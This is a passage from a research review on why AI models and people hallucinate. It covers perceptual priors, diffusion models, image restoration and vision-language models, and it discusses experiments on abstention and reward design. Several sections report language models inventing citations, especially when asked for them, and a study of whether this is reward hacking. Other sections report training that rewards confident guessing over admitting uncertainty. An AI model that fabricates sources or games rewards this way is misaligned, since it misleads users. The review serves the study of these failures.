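One program ran about 1.3% faster after a change that Claude said would reduce cache misses, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In the network task, Claude correctly blamed a switch of training method for unstable training, but the fix it chose left the network's error 52% higher.

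Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much the model could observe, since the network's measurements are more direct than the processor's. The two jobs differ in other ways, including the number of available actions (12 and 24), so his explanation remains a guess. He also assumed the explanations were coherent, without measuring their coherence, because the required format imposed a chain of reasoning.

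The scores measure whether Claude's explanations were true of the program or the network. They don't show whether Claude chose its actions because of those explanations, since a false theory can guide an action as well as a true one. A researcher could test this by replacing the written explanation with a different one before Claude chooses. If Claude still picked the same action, the explanation probably had little effect on the choice.

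## What explains false detail in images and in perception?

A model that answers questions about a photograph has the relevant facts in its input, unlike a model asked for a stranger's birthday. Yet it may report a banana in a fruit bowl that holds only apples and pears. Missing mass doesn't explain this error, because the photograph shows what is in the bowl. A theory of human perception explains it better. According to this theory, people combine what they sense with what they expect, and hallucinate when the expectation outweighs the evidence.

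### A banana that probably isn't there

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. In terms of odds, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose nine in ten fruit bowls hold a banana, so the prior odds are 9 to 1. A dim photograph of one bowl shows no obvious banana, and such a photograph is four times as likely if the bowl has none, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. The odds that the bowl holds a banana are then 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which is a probability of 2.25/3.25, or about 69%.

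So an observer should still think there is a banana, although the photograph suggests otherwise. The reasoning is sound, but answering "yes" will be wrong for 31% of such bowls, so some false details are good guesses from poor evidence.

In the strong-priors theory, the observer also gives the expectation more weight than it deserves. An observer who counts the prior odds twice, for example, gets odds of 9 × 9 × 1/4 = 20.25, or a probability of 95%. This observer and one who counts them once both say "yes" to the dim photograph, but the one who counts them twice is more confident and harder to correct. To change their mind, the evidence against a banana must be stronger than 81 to 1, rather than 9 to 1.

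Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum (2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81), so this is a case of the weighted demands described earlier, except that Bayes' rule fixes both weights at 1. Researchers who know the true odds can therefore measure whether someone gives the prior too much weight.

### Tones that nobody played

In *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017) trained people to expect a sound and then withheld it. Participants listened for a tone in white noise while a checkerboard appeared on a screen. The researchers first found the volume at which each person could just detect the tone. In early trials, they often played the tone at that volume with the checkerboard, so people learned to expect the two together. Over 12 blocks of 30 trials, they increasingly played fainter tones or none.

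They recruited four groups, to separate hearing voices from being ill:

| | Hears voices daily | Doesn't hear voices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychotic illness | 15 people | 14 people |
| No diagnosis | 15 people | 15 people |

All four groups sometimes reported tones that nobody had played. The voice-hearers, with or without a diagnosis, did so more often and with more confidence, which they showed by holding down the response button longer. The groups detected tones at threshold volume about equally well. They differed only when the tone was absent or very faint, which is when an expectation should matter most.

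Powers and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model to each person's answers. Its parameter ν is 1 if someone weights expectation and sound equally, and higher if they give expectation more weight. ν was higher in voice-hearers, again regardless of diagnosis. Psychosis was instead associated with being worse at recognising that the link between checkerboard and tone was changing.

Corlett, Horga and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations and Strong Priors*, based a general theory on results like these. They argue that overly precise expectations can cause hallucinations even in healthy people, and that people who hallucinate in daily life are more susceptible. Later work mostly supports the second claim. According to *Hallucination Proneness is Linked to Over-Reliance on Internal Priors for Noisy Speech*, conditioning experiments in several samples have linked hallucination proneness to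 reliance on learned expectations. *Psychosis Risk is Associated with Increased Multimodal Reports of Socially Salient Content* describes a related result in over 800 adolescents and young adults. Those at high risk of psychosis reported more faces and speech in degraded pictures and sounds.

### Hearing a tone or only reporting one

Some people may be readier to report a voice without actually hearing one. *Hallucinations and auditory-verbal signal detection studies* (Medcalf-Bell, Moseley and Barkus, 2026) pooled 15 studies in which 1,391 people listened for a voice in noise. Those who hallucinated, or were prone to, were readier to report a voice, by just over half a standard deviation overall (0.88 in patients and 0.43 in other people). The results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find the opposite. A strong expectation of a voice would produce this pattern, but so would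 a lower standard for reporting one.

In the vision experiments reported in *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience*, making a stimulus more common, or penalizing misses more heavily, changed how often people reported seeing nothing at all, but apparently not the contrast they experienced. Powers and colleagues also made their tone common at first, which could have changed what their participants reported without changing what they heard.

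They reply that brain areas that respond to real tones were more active when people reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. This is fairly good evidence of a real experience, though imagining a tone might activate those areas too. They also reply that, in their model, the groups differ in perception and not in how they respond. This is less convincing because the response parameter they show is decision noise, not readiness to say "yes". *Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (Fry, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) suggests asking people to judge what a stimulus was like instead of whether it was there.

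Even if the experiences are real, strong priors may not be the cause. Fry and colleagues point out that weak evidence could have the same effect. Some people who lose their sight begin to see things that aren't there, and restoring their vision can stop the hallucinations. In the fruit bowl example, a photograph too dark to show anything has a likelihood ratio of 1, so belief in the banana rises from 69% to 90% although the prior is unchanged. Fry and colleagues expect hallucinations from weak evidence to come with low confidence, which would count against this explanation for the confident voice-hearers. But weaker evidence can also raise confidence, as it does in the fruit bowl example.

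A third possibility is circular inference, in which the brain mistakes its own expectation for incoming evidence and counts it again. In the bowl example, this gives 95%, the same as an overweighted prior, so that answer alone can't distinguish the two.

*Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) changed the theory more substantially. It simulated listeners and treated a strong prior as slow learning, because someone who clings to an expectation barely updates it. Slow learning produced more "yes" answers and more confident false alarms only when the listener also started out expecting a signal. A slow learner who starts without a bias will stay close to unbiased. But other models produced the same results, including one that learns faster from sounds than from silences, and standard listening tasks are poor at telling these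 models apart. The paper proposes a task that separately varies how often a signal occurs and the reward for answering "yes".

Some findings even point to weak priors. *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* describes evidence that people who hallucinate fail to dampen predictable sensations, possibly including those of their own inner speech. *Multisensory perceptual and causal inference is largely preserved in medicated post-acute individuals* notes that comparisons of schizophrenia patients with healthy people have found both too much reliance on priors and too little. Corlett and colleagues think interactions between levels of processing can reconcile these results. They may be right, but the theory can accommodate almost any result unless it specifies in advance which level has the strong prior.

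### How an image model draws a sixth finger

Image generators can go wrong at an earlier point, because the expectation they learn may itself be faulty. Many of them are diffusion models, which work like this:

1. During training, a program adds random noise to real images in many small steps (often 1,000) until only noise is left.
2. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in these images at every stage.
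3. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise that the network estimates.

Each removal of noise makes the image more like the training images. If those fall into separate kinds, the correct direction changes abruptly at the border between two kinds. Neural networks have trouble learning abrupt changes and smooth them out, so the correction near the border is too small and some images end up between the two kinds.

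Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, first showed this with single numbers instead of images. They trained a model on 50,000 numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. It occasionally generated numbers between the clusters, where the training data had none. When they replaced the network's estimate with the exact direction, which they could calculate in this simple case, the in-between numbers disappeared, which is strong evidence that smoothing caused them. More training data also made them rarer.

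They then used small pictures divided into three columns, the first for a triangle, the second for a square and the third for a pentagon. Each shape appeared half the time and never more than once. About 5% of the generated pictures broke this rule, for example by including two squares. The model had blended "square at the top" and "square at the bottom" in its internal representation, rather than in the pixels, and produced a picture with both. There are only eight combinations of shapes, and a few hundred examples would almost certainly include them all, so this error too is hard to blame on missing facts.

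Finally, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 clear photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the hands it generated had missing fingers, and others had as many as eight. The clear photographs rule out a common explanation for such mistakes, which is that hands in training photographs are often small or partly hidden. Smoothing between poses is a plausible alternative, but the researchers couldn't repeat their decisive test because nobody can calculate the exact direction for photographs of hands.

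They also found that when an image is going wrong, the model's estimate of the finished picture keeps changing late in generation. A filter based on this removed 95% of the impossible-shape pictures and kept 95% of the others. For hands, it removed 80% of the faulty images and kept 81% of the good ones. Unlike semantic entropy, the filter needs only one run.

### Sharp scans and accurate ones

An image restoration program has to work out an original image from evidence, such as a blurred or incomplete medical scan, but many originals could have produced the same scan. The program can show something close to the average of those originals, which is blurry, or choose one sharp possibility, which looks real but may contain details that aren't in the patient's body.

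Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024) prove in *Looks Too Good To Be True* that this conflict is unavoidable. Their simplest case is a single pixel whose true brightness varies around zero with a variance of 1, recorded by a camera that adds noise with the same variance. The best estimate is half the camera's reading, and its error has a variance of 0.5. But these estimates vary less than real pixels do, so an image made of them looks too smooth. To make the image look real, the program has to add random variation with a variance of 0.5. The program cannot determine whether its estimate is too high or too low, so the added variation is unrelated to the existing error. The total error therefore has a variance of 1, double the minimum.

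The general result is that perfect realism requires

N(X̂ − X | Y) ≥ 2 N(X | Y)

where X is the original, Y the damaged image and X̂ the restored one. N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a bell curve. "Perfect realism" is a strict condition: given the same damaged image, the program's restorations must follow the same distribution as the possible originals.

Most of the added uncertainty comes from the last small gain in realism. On the scale that Cohen and colleagues use for the pixel, 0 is perfect realism and higher scores are worse. By their formula, the uncertainty is twice the minimum at a score of 0, but only 1.41 times the minimum at 0.1 and 1.07 times at 1. Developers can therefore gain a lot of reliability by accepting slightly unnatural images. A blurry patch in a scan signals uncertainty, as "I don't know" does in text. Training for realism discourages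 such blur, much as right-or-wrong marking discourages abstention.

In tests on enlarging photographs and filling in missing regions, no method combined high realism with low uncertainty. Cohen and colleagues did not test medical scans, though the theorem applies to any process that loses information. The theorem also doesn't distinguish harmless errors, such as a misplaced blade of grass, from dangerous ones, such as an invented tumour. Dangerous errors are still difficult to measure. *HalluGen* (2025) explains that experts have to label invented details by hand and often disagree, and it proposes creating artificial ones in known locations.

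### Objects that belong in the scene

A model that describes pictures usually has a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a language model, which writes the description. The language model has learned from text which things tend to appear together. In a 2018 example from Anna Rohrbach and colleagues, a captioning model described a woman sitting on a bench, but the photograph contained no bench.

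*NoLan* (2026) tested whether the vision encoder or the language model causes LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, to report absent objects. It selected questions the model had gotten wrong in this way, such as whether a picture contains an elephant, and tested the vision encoder alone on them. The encoder identified whether the object was there with high accuracy, so *NoLan* attributes the errors to the language model's priors. This resembles a control failure, since the model contains the right information but doesn't use it, although the information could also be lost before it reaches the language model.

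The absent objects in this test were chosen at random, so most of them were not typical of the scene, which makes it a weak test of the banana kind of error. The same benchmark, POPE, has a harder version that asks about absent objects often found alongside those in the picture. Models made more mistakes on that version in the 2023 paper that introduced the benchmark.

Altered pictures of familiar things provide a more direct test. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues added a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo, made similar changes to pictures of animals and board games, and asked leading models to count. The models were right only about 17% of the time and often gave the usual number. They may give too much weight to prior expectations, since a clear picture of four stripes should outweigh almost any expectation. They could also be bad at counting stripes, in which case they have little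 evidence from the picture and it is reasonable to rely on the logo's usual design. Researchers face the same choice between strong priors and weak evidence as explanations when they study people who hear voices.

Under either explanation, familiarity causes the error, so more text about the Adidas logo would, if anything, make the fourth stripe harder for a model to report. This differs from an error about an obscure sculptor's birthday, which more text about her would help correct.

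## Which experiments tell the theories apart?

To tell two theories apart, an experiment must change something that affects hallucination according to one theory but not the other. The table lists the main theories and, for each, a change that should affect hallucination if the theory is right.

| Theory | Cause of hallucination | Change that should matter | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
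| Statistical | The training text doesn't settle the fact | State the fact more often in training | Errors about arbitrary facts stay as common however often the text states them |
| Incentive | Training rewards guessing over abstaining | Penalise errors, but not abstentions, in training | Models trained with and without the penalty guess equally often |
| Control failure | The model answers despite an internal signal that it lacks the answer | Strengthen the signal or its effect on the answer | This stops right answers as often as wrong ones |
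| Multi-constraint | Other demands outweigh truth | Add or remove a demand in the prompt | An irrelevant instruction of the same length has the same effect |
| Failed checking, as in some patients | The model doesn't check its candidate answer | Make it check before it answers | It can't recognise its errors even when asked to check |
| Strong priors | A familiar association outweighs the evidence in the prompt | Make the association rarer in training, or the evidence clearer | Neither change affects the error rate |

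Some of these theories are compatible. For example, the incentive account concerns training and the control-failure theory concerns the mechanism inside the finished model, so an experiment that changed the reward could support the first without counting against the second.

Other predictions do conflict. The statistical account predicts that more training text will reduce errors like the sculptor's wrong birthday, while the strong-priors theory predicts that it will increase errors like the miscounted Adidas stripes.

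### The fake-citation study

Language models may invent references because they can't recall real ones, or because training has favoured answers that look well sourced. Naboulsi (2026) tried to tell these two explanations apart in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analyses before putting any question to a model.

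The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine, in three equal groups:

- known questions, which call for well-known works;
- obscure questions, for which a real work exists but has only 2 to 49 citations;
- unanswerable questions, which have no correct citation.

Twelve checkpoints (saved versions of a model) answered every question. Three model families had four checkpoints each: the base model, the version after training on example answers, the version after training on preferences, and the final release.

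A model that invents citations only because it can't recall real ones should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions, because it can't produce a real citation for either. Naboulsi predicted that if a model had instead learned to fabricate for reward, post-training would raise fabrication most on the obscure questions, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

Post-training made fabrication far more common. On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in the final models. Base models rarely cite anything, so their lower rate doesn't show that they are more careful. The OLMo 2 base model gave a citation in 5.3% of its answers, and the final version did in 76%.

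But the rise was about as steep on known questions as on obscure ones. With twelve checkpoints, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi then added three more checkpoints, which raised that chance to 83%, and the estimate moved slightly in the opposite direction. This counts against Naboulsi's specific prediction more than against the incentive account in general. If a grader never checks citations, an invented citation gets as much reward on an unanswerable question as on an obscure one.

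The timing of the increase is a bigger problem for an explanation based on reward. After training on example answers alone, the odds of fabrication were 10 times those of the base models, and by the final stage 17 times. So most of the increase came before any training on preferences or rewards. The models' imitation of well-referenced examples could explain this early increase.

The clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. One version asked the question, and another also asked for at least two academic citations.

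| Checkpoints | Fabrication, plain question | Fabrication, citations requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base (of 12) | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained (of 12) | 34.2% | 73.7% |
| Base (of 15) | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| Post-trained (of 15) | 35.2% | 74.9% |

Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models, relative to base models, by 47.8 percentage points across twelve checkpoints and by 41.5 points when the set was expanded to fifteen. The fall in fabrication among base models is less reliable. In the Qwen2.5-72B base model, one of the added checkpoints, fabrication rose from 48% to 72%.

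Longer answers have more room for citations, so a third prompt asked for several thorough paragraphs but didn't mention sources. Post-trained models then fabricated citations in 45% of answers, 28 points less than when asked for citations, so length explains only part of the increase. The number of citations explains more, since an answer counts as fabricated if even one of its citations is. When a fourth prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

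The absolute rates are less reliable than these differences. An AI judge with web search decided most of the doubtful cases. In a test sample of 150 citations, the judge flagged 78% of those that Naboulsi considered fabricated, and Naboulsi agreed with 78% of its flags. Only Naboulsi labelled the sample, so nobody knows how far another expert would agree with the labels. The judge also became more likely to call citations fabricated partway through, though Naboulsi found no sign that this favoured particular training stages. After a hand check exposed errors in the database matching, Naboulsi re-examined 6,852 citations that the databases had accepted. Without that correction, the 47.8-point effect is 33.5 points, and the 28-point difference from the length control is 13 points.

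Ordinary instruction-following could also produce these results. Post-trained models comply with requests more readily than base models do. A model that is asked to supply two sources, and can't check whether they exist, may invent them to comply even if training never rewarded invention. The length control doesn't rule this out. The results also fit a multi-constraint account, in which the request for citations is the added demand.

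Naboulsi found that a reward for citing would favour the models that fabricate. A simple scoring program that used only surface features of citations rated the final model's answer above the base model's in 86% of pairs. This advantage almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward for the number of citations is therefore a plausible cause of fabrication, but this result isn't evidence that developers used one.

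### Changing the reward in training

Equally capable models hallucinate at very different rates on AA-Omniscience, which fits the incentive account, but those models differ in many other ways. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the reward by training copies of the same model. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. "I don't know" also lost 1 point in one version but scored 0 in the other. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B over four sets of factual questions, answered without documents to consult.

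| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining scores −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstaining scores 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

This is the best evidence for the incentive account so far. Changing one number in the reward removed two-thirds of the wrong answers and less than a sixth of the right ones. The result counts against any theory that explains assistants' false answers by missing knowledge alone. It also gives some support to the control-failure theory, because the model could evidently learn which answers to withhold. A pilot study in *KARL* (2026) likewise found that a right-or-wrong reward improved accuracy but eliminated abstention.

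In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on four-option medical exam questions and varied the reward for abstaining in steps. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Qwen 3 4B: abstained | Qwen 3 4B: wrong | Granite 3.3 2B: abstained | Granite 3.3 2B: wrong |
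| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 39% | 0% | 51% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 6.5% | 33% | 7% | 46% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 27% | 78% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 41% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

Abstention rose with the reward in both models, as the incentive account predicts. Granite's collapse into silence fits too. It was right on only 47% of the questions before training, so unless it could tell which ones, always abstaining would score better than always answering once the threshold reached 50%. (The test set had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are rough.)

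The reward did not make Granite abstain on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite had almost never abstained on these problems before training with the reward, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. When Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples of "I don't know" and then applied the reward, it abstained on 39% of the problems. So a better reward may not be enough on its own to make a model abstain.

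### Stating the cost of an error in the prompt

A penalty described in the prompt has much less effect than one applied in training. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties from 0.1 to 100, and how often the models abstained hardly changed. They then applied the scoring rule themselves, withholding an answer if the model's stated confidence was too low for the penalty. With penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten listed models on Humanity's Last Exam.

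Wang and colleagues conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it, as the control-failure theory holds. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because all ten improved scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by always abstaining.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested the effect of the stated threshold separately from that of the instruction's wording. Twelve open checkpoints with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered the same 500 questions under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

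The models may have lacked an estimate of how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon gave them a candidate answer and its probability of being correct, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so at least part of the failure lies in using a probability even when one is supplied. Two larger models did much better on this test but still barely adjusted how often they abstained on ordinary questions.

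The models did have some usable information about whether their answers were right. Moon asked them to judge their own answers, converted the judgements into probabilities using questions with known answers, and then applied the threshold to those probabilities instead of leaving that step to the models. At a threshold of 50%, this method kept answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. When the models were left to follow the "I abstain" line themselves, they answered only 7%. But a conversion fitted to one set of trivia questions could do worse on another set than always abstaining, so the same judgement doesn't always correspond to the same probability of being right.

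Other studies also found that the wording of the prompt matters more than the penalty. When Zong and colleagues simply told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5-mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) varied the penalty and the instruction separately on questions with no correct option, and according to Moon the instruction had the larger effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 leading models with penalties of up to 100 points. Moon reports that stating a penalty had only a partial effect, while separate models trained for each penalty did well at high penalties.

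None of this refutes the incentive account, which is about what training rewards. Multi-constraint accounts gain support because the form of reply a prompt allows makes such a large difference, though instruction-following also explains that.

### Turning confidence up and down

A direct test of control failure has to change the confidence signal. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) did this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using Gemma 3 27B and 500 multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between confident and less confident correct answers, then added or subtracted a small amount of that difference while the model processed new questions. Adding it made the model abstain less and subtracting it made the model abstain more, even though the questions and the model's stored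 knowledge stayed the same.

This supports one half of the control-failure theory, that models carry an internal signal relevant to abstaining. It fits less well with the other half, because the signal did affect the decision. The theory could still hold if the signal affects the decision only weakly, or if the threshold for answering is set too low. The method is also somewhat circular, because Kumaran and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the model strongly preferred it to abstaining. They may therefore have strengthened a preference for answering rather than confidence in a fact.

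*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) offers a rival explanation, that models can't reliably tell their errors from their correct answers. It cites work in which researchers trained models to confess to deliberate rule-breaking, but the models did not learn to confess to hallucinations. If models have little internal signal of which answers are wrong, better control over when they abstain won't help much. The Commit-Abstain Circuit gives some support to this view, since amplifying the components that promote abstention suppressed good answers nearly as much as bad ones.

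Naboulsi found evidence on the other side. A classifier trained on the internal activity of one small model, Tülu 3 8B, separated fabricated citations from real ones on new questions with an AUROC of 0.89. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on the same citations. So the model's internal activity contains information about which citations are fake, but that information may be specific to citations, and nobody has tested whether the model can use it.

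### Changing the form of the answer

*PhantomFill* (2026) varies only the output format, using inputs that contain no evidence for the requested information. Models reply in ordinary prose or fill in JSON, a format with named fields that other software can read. When the JSON format required an answer in every field and offered no way to report missing evidence, all nine open models and GPT-5.5 fabricated answers every time.

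That result is partly built into the task, because an honest model would have had to break the format. GPT-5.5 invented a customer sentiment in 20 of 20 trials when it had to choose from a fixed list, but it never invented customer quotations, and wrote disclaimers in those fields instead. When every field allowed "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 always used it, but the open models still fabricated 60–100% of the time. The multi-constraint account explains the contrast within GPT-5.5's results well, since the same model with the same evidence fabricates when the form doesn't allow an honest answer. To explain the open models, we also have to assume that they give more weight to filling in the form.

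Asking a model for more items doesn't necessarily make it produce falsehoods. *Padding to k* (2026) asked models to extract 1, 3 or 5 items from a document. Most lengthened their lists to meet the minimum, but mainly by adding real text from the document that didn't belong in the list. A multi-constraint account allows for relevance to fail before truth, but didn't predict it.

Less rigid changes of form also affect hallucination rates. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on programming and found a difference of 21 percentage points between prompts framed as documentation and those framed as questions. The statistical account doesn't explain this difference, because the models had the same training in both cases.

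### Changing how often a fact appears

In the experiments with invented films and biographies, hallucination rose with the singleton rate. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found a related pattern for real papers. Models invented a paper's authors less often the more citations it had, and the correlation was almost the same for three wordings of the prompt. This pattern favours the statistical account, although citation counts are only a rough guide to how often a paper appears in training text.

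Repetition can also cause errors. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model was asked which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but had no association with the All-Stars. The model chose Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton than with Stewart.

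To test the idea, the researchers invented 50 pairs of people who shared several facts, and trained three existing models further on text about them. They varied how often the text linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. As the imbalance grew, mentioning that fact shifted the models' preference further towards the person it had appeared with more often. The effect was about ten times as large in one model as in another, but in the same direction in all three.

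This result supports the strong-priors explanation and makes missing knowledge a less complete one. However, the experiment measured shifts in preference, not the number of wrong answers. Tong and colleagues found that, in Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists, associations were about as strong behind right answers as behind wrong ones. The strength of an association therefore doesn't predict an error unless the strength of the opposing evidence is also known.

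*Knowledge-Driven Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the evidence instead. Models had to turn accounts of processes, some of them atypical, into formal diagrams, and they sometimes drew the usual process rather than the one they were given. Telling them to follow the input strictly cut errors from 27 to 13 for written descriptions and from 20 to 10 for event logs. The logs, which are less ambiguous, produced fewer errors under both instructions, as the strong-priors theory predicts. The effect of the instruction fits a multi-constraint account equally well.

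### Interrupting an error

Failed checking has had fewer direct tests. In the snowballing experiments, ChatGPT and GPT-4 could often recognise their own false justifications when asked separately, which fits the theory. *The Future of Facts* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by using made-up facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. After training on these facts, a model has to name the cure and, separately, accept or reject a proposed one. If it rejects the same wrong answers it gives, failed checking is a good explanation. If it accepts them, reminding it to check won't help.

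*From Architecture to Output* (2026) has a design that could separate failed checking from a demand for consistency. It stops an answer at the first error, substitutes the right answer, and lets the model continue. It also asks the model the same question from scratch. If the model then answers correctly, the substitution gives it no new knowledge, so a fall in later errors on those questions would suggest that the model had been building on its mistake.

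### A crossed experiment

None of these experiments varies the training reward and the prompt's demands together, so they can't settle whether Naboulsi's models fabricated because of past rewards or because of the request in front of them. The following design could:

1. Take one model and measure what it knows about a large set of papers. Wei and colleagues counted a question as beyond a model's knowledge if none of 256 sampled answers was right, and the same test would work here.
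2. Train two copies on plain questions. For one, abstaining costs as much as an error. For the other, only errors cost anything.
3. Measure knowledge again, and keep only the questions on which both copies still have the same knowledge as before.
4. Give both copies three versions of each question: a plain one, one that also demands an author, title and year, and, as a control, one with an irrelevant instruction of the same length. "I don't know" must remain a permitted reply in all three.

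The table uses made-up figures to show how often each copy might invent a paper it hasn't learned about. Where the demand has an effect, it multiplies the odds of inventing one by four.

| If this is right | Guessing rewarded: plain | Guessing rewarded: with demand | Errors penalised: plain | Errors penalised: with demand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the reward matters | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
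| Only the demand matters | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Both matter, independently | 60% | 86% | 20% | 50% |
| The demand matters only after a reward for guessing | 60% | 86% | 20% | 20% |

If the demand has no effect once training penalises errors, the incentive account can explain results like Naboulsi's without a separate theory of competing demands. If the demand multiplies the odds equally in both copies, the multi-constraint account explains something that the reward doesn't.

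One of Moon's results suggests that prompts can override what a model learned in training. After Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples of when to answer and when to abstain, the model answered only 1% of questions at a threshold of 75%. With "Keep your reply to a few words" added to the prompt, it answered more than 93%. But the model learned from examples rather than rewards, and the added line might have had this effect only because it made the prompt unlike those in training.

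The main practical difficulty is keeping both copies from always guessing or always abstaining. Wei and colleagues' model never abstained when abstaining was penalised as much as an error, and Granite always abstained when the reward for abstaining was too high. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) treats such collapses as a general hazard of penalising errors in reinforcement learning. A copy that always guesses can't guess more when a demand is added, so researchers would need to try several rewards and compare copies that sometimes answer and sometimes abstain.
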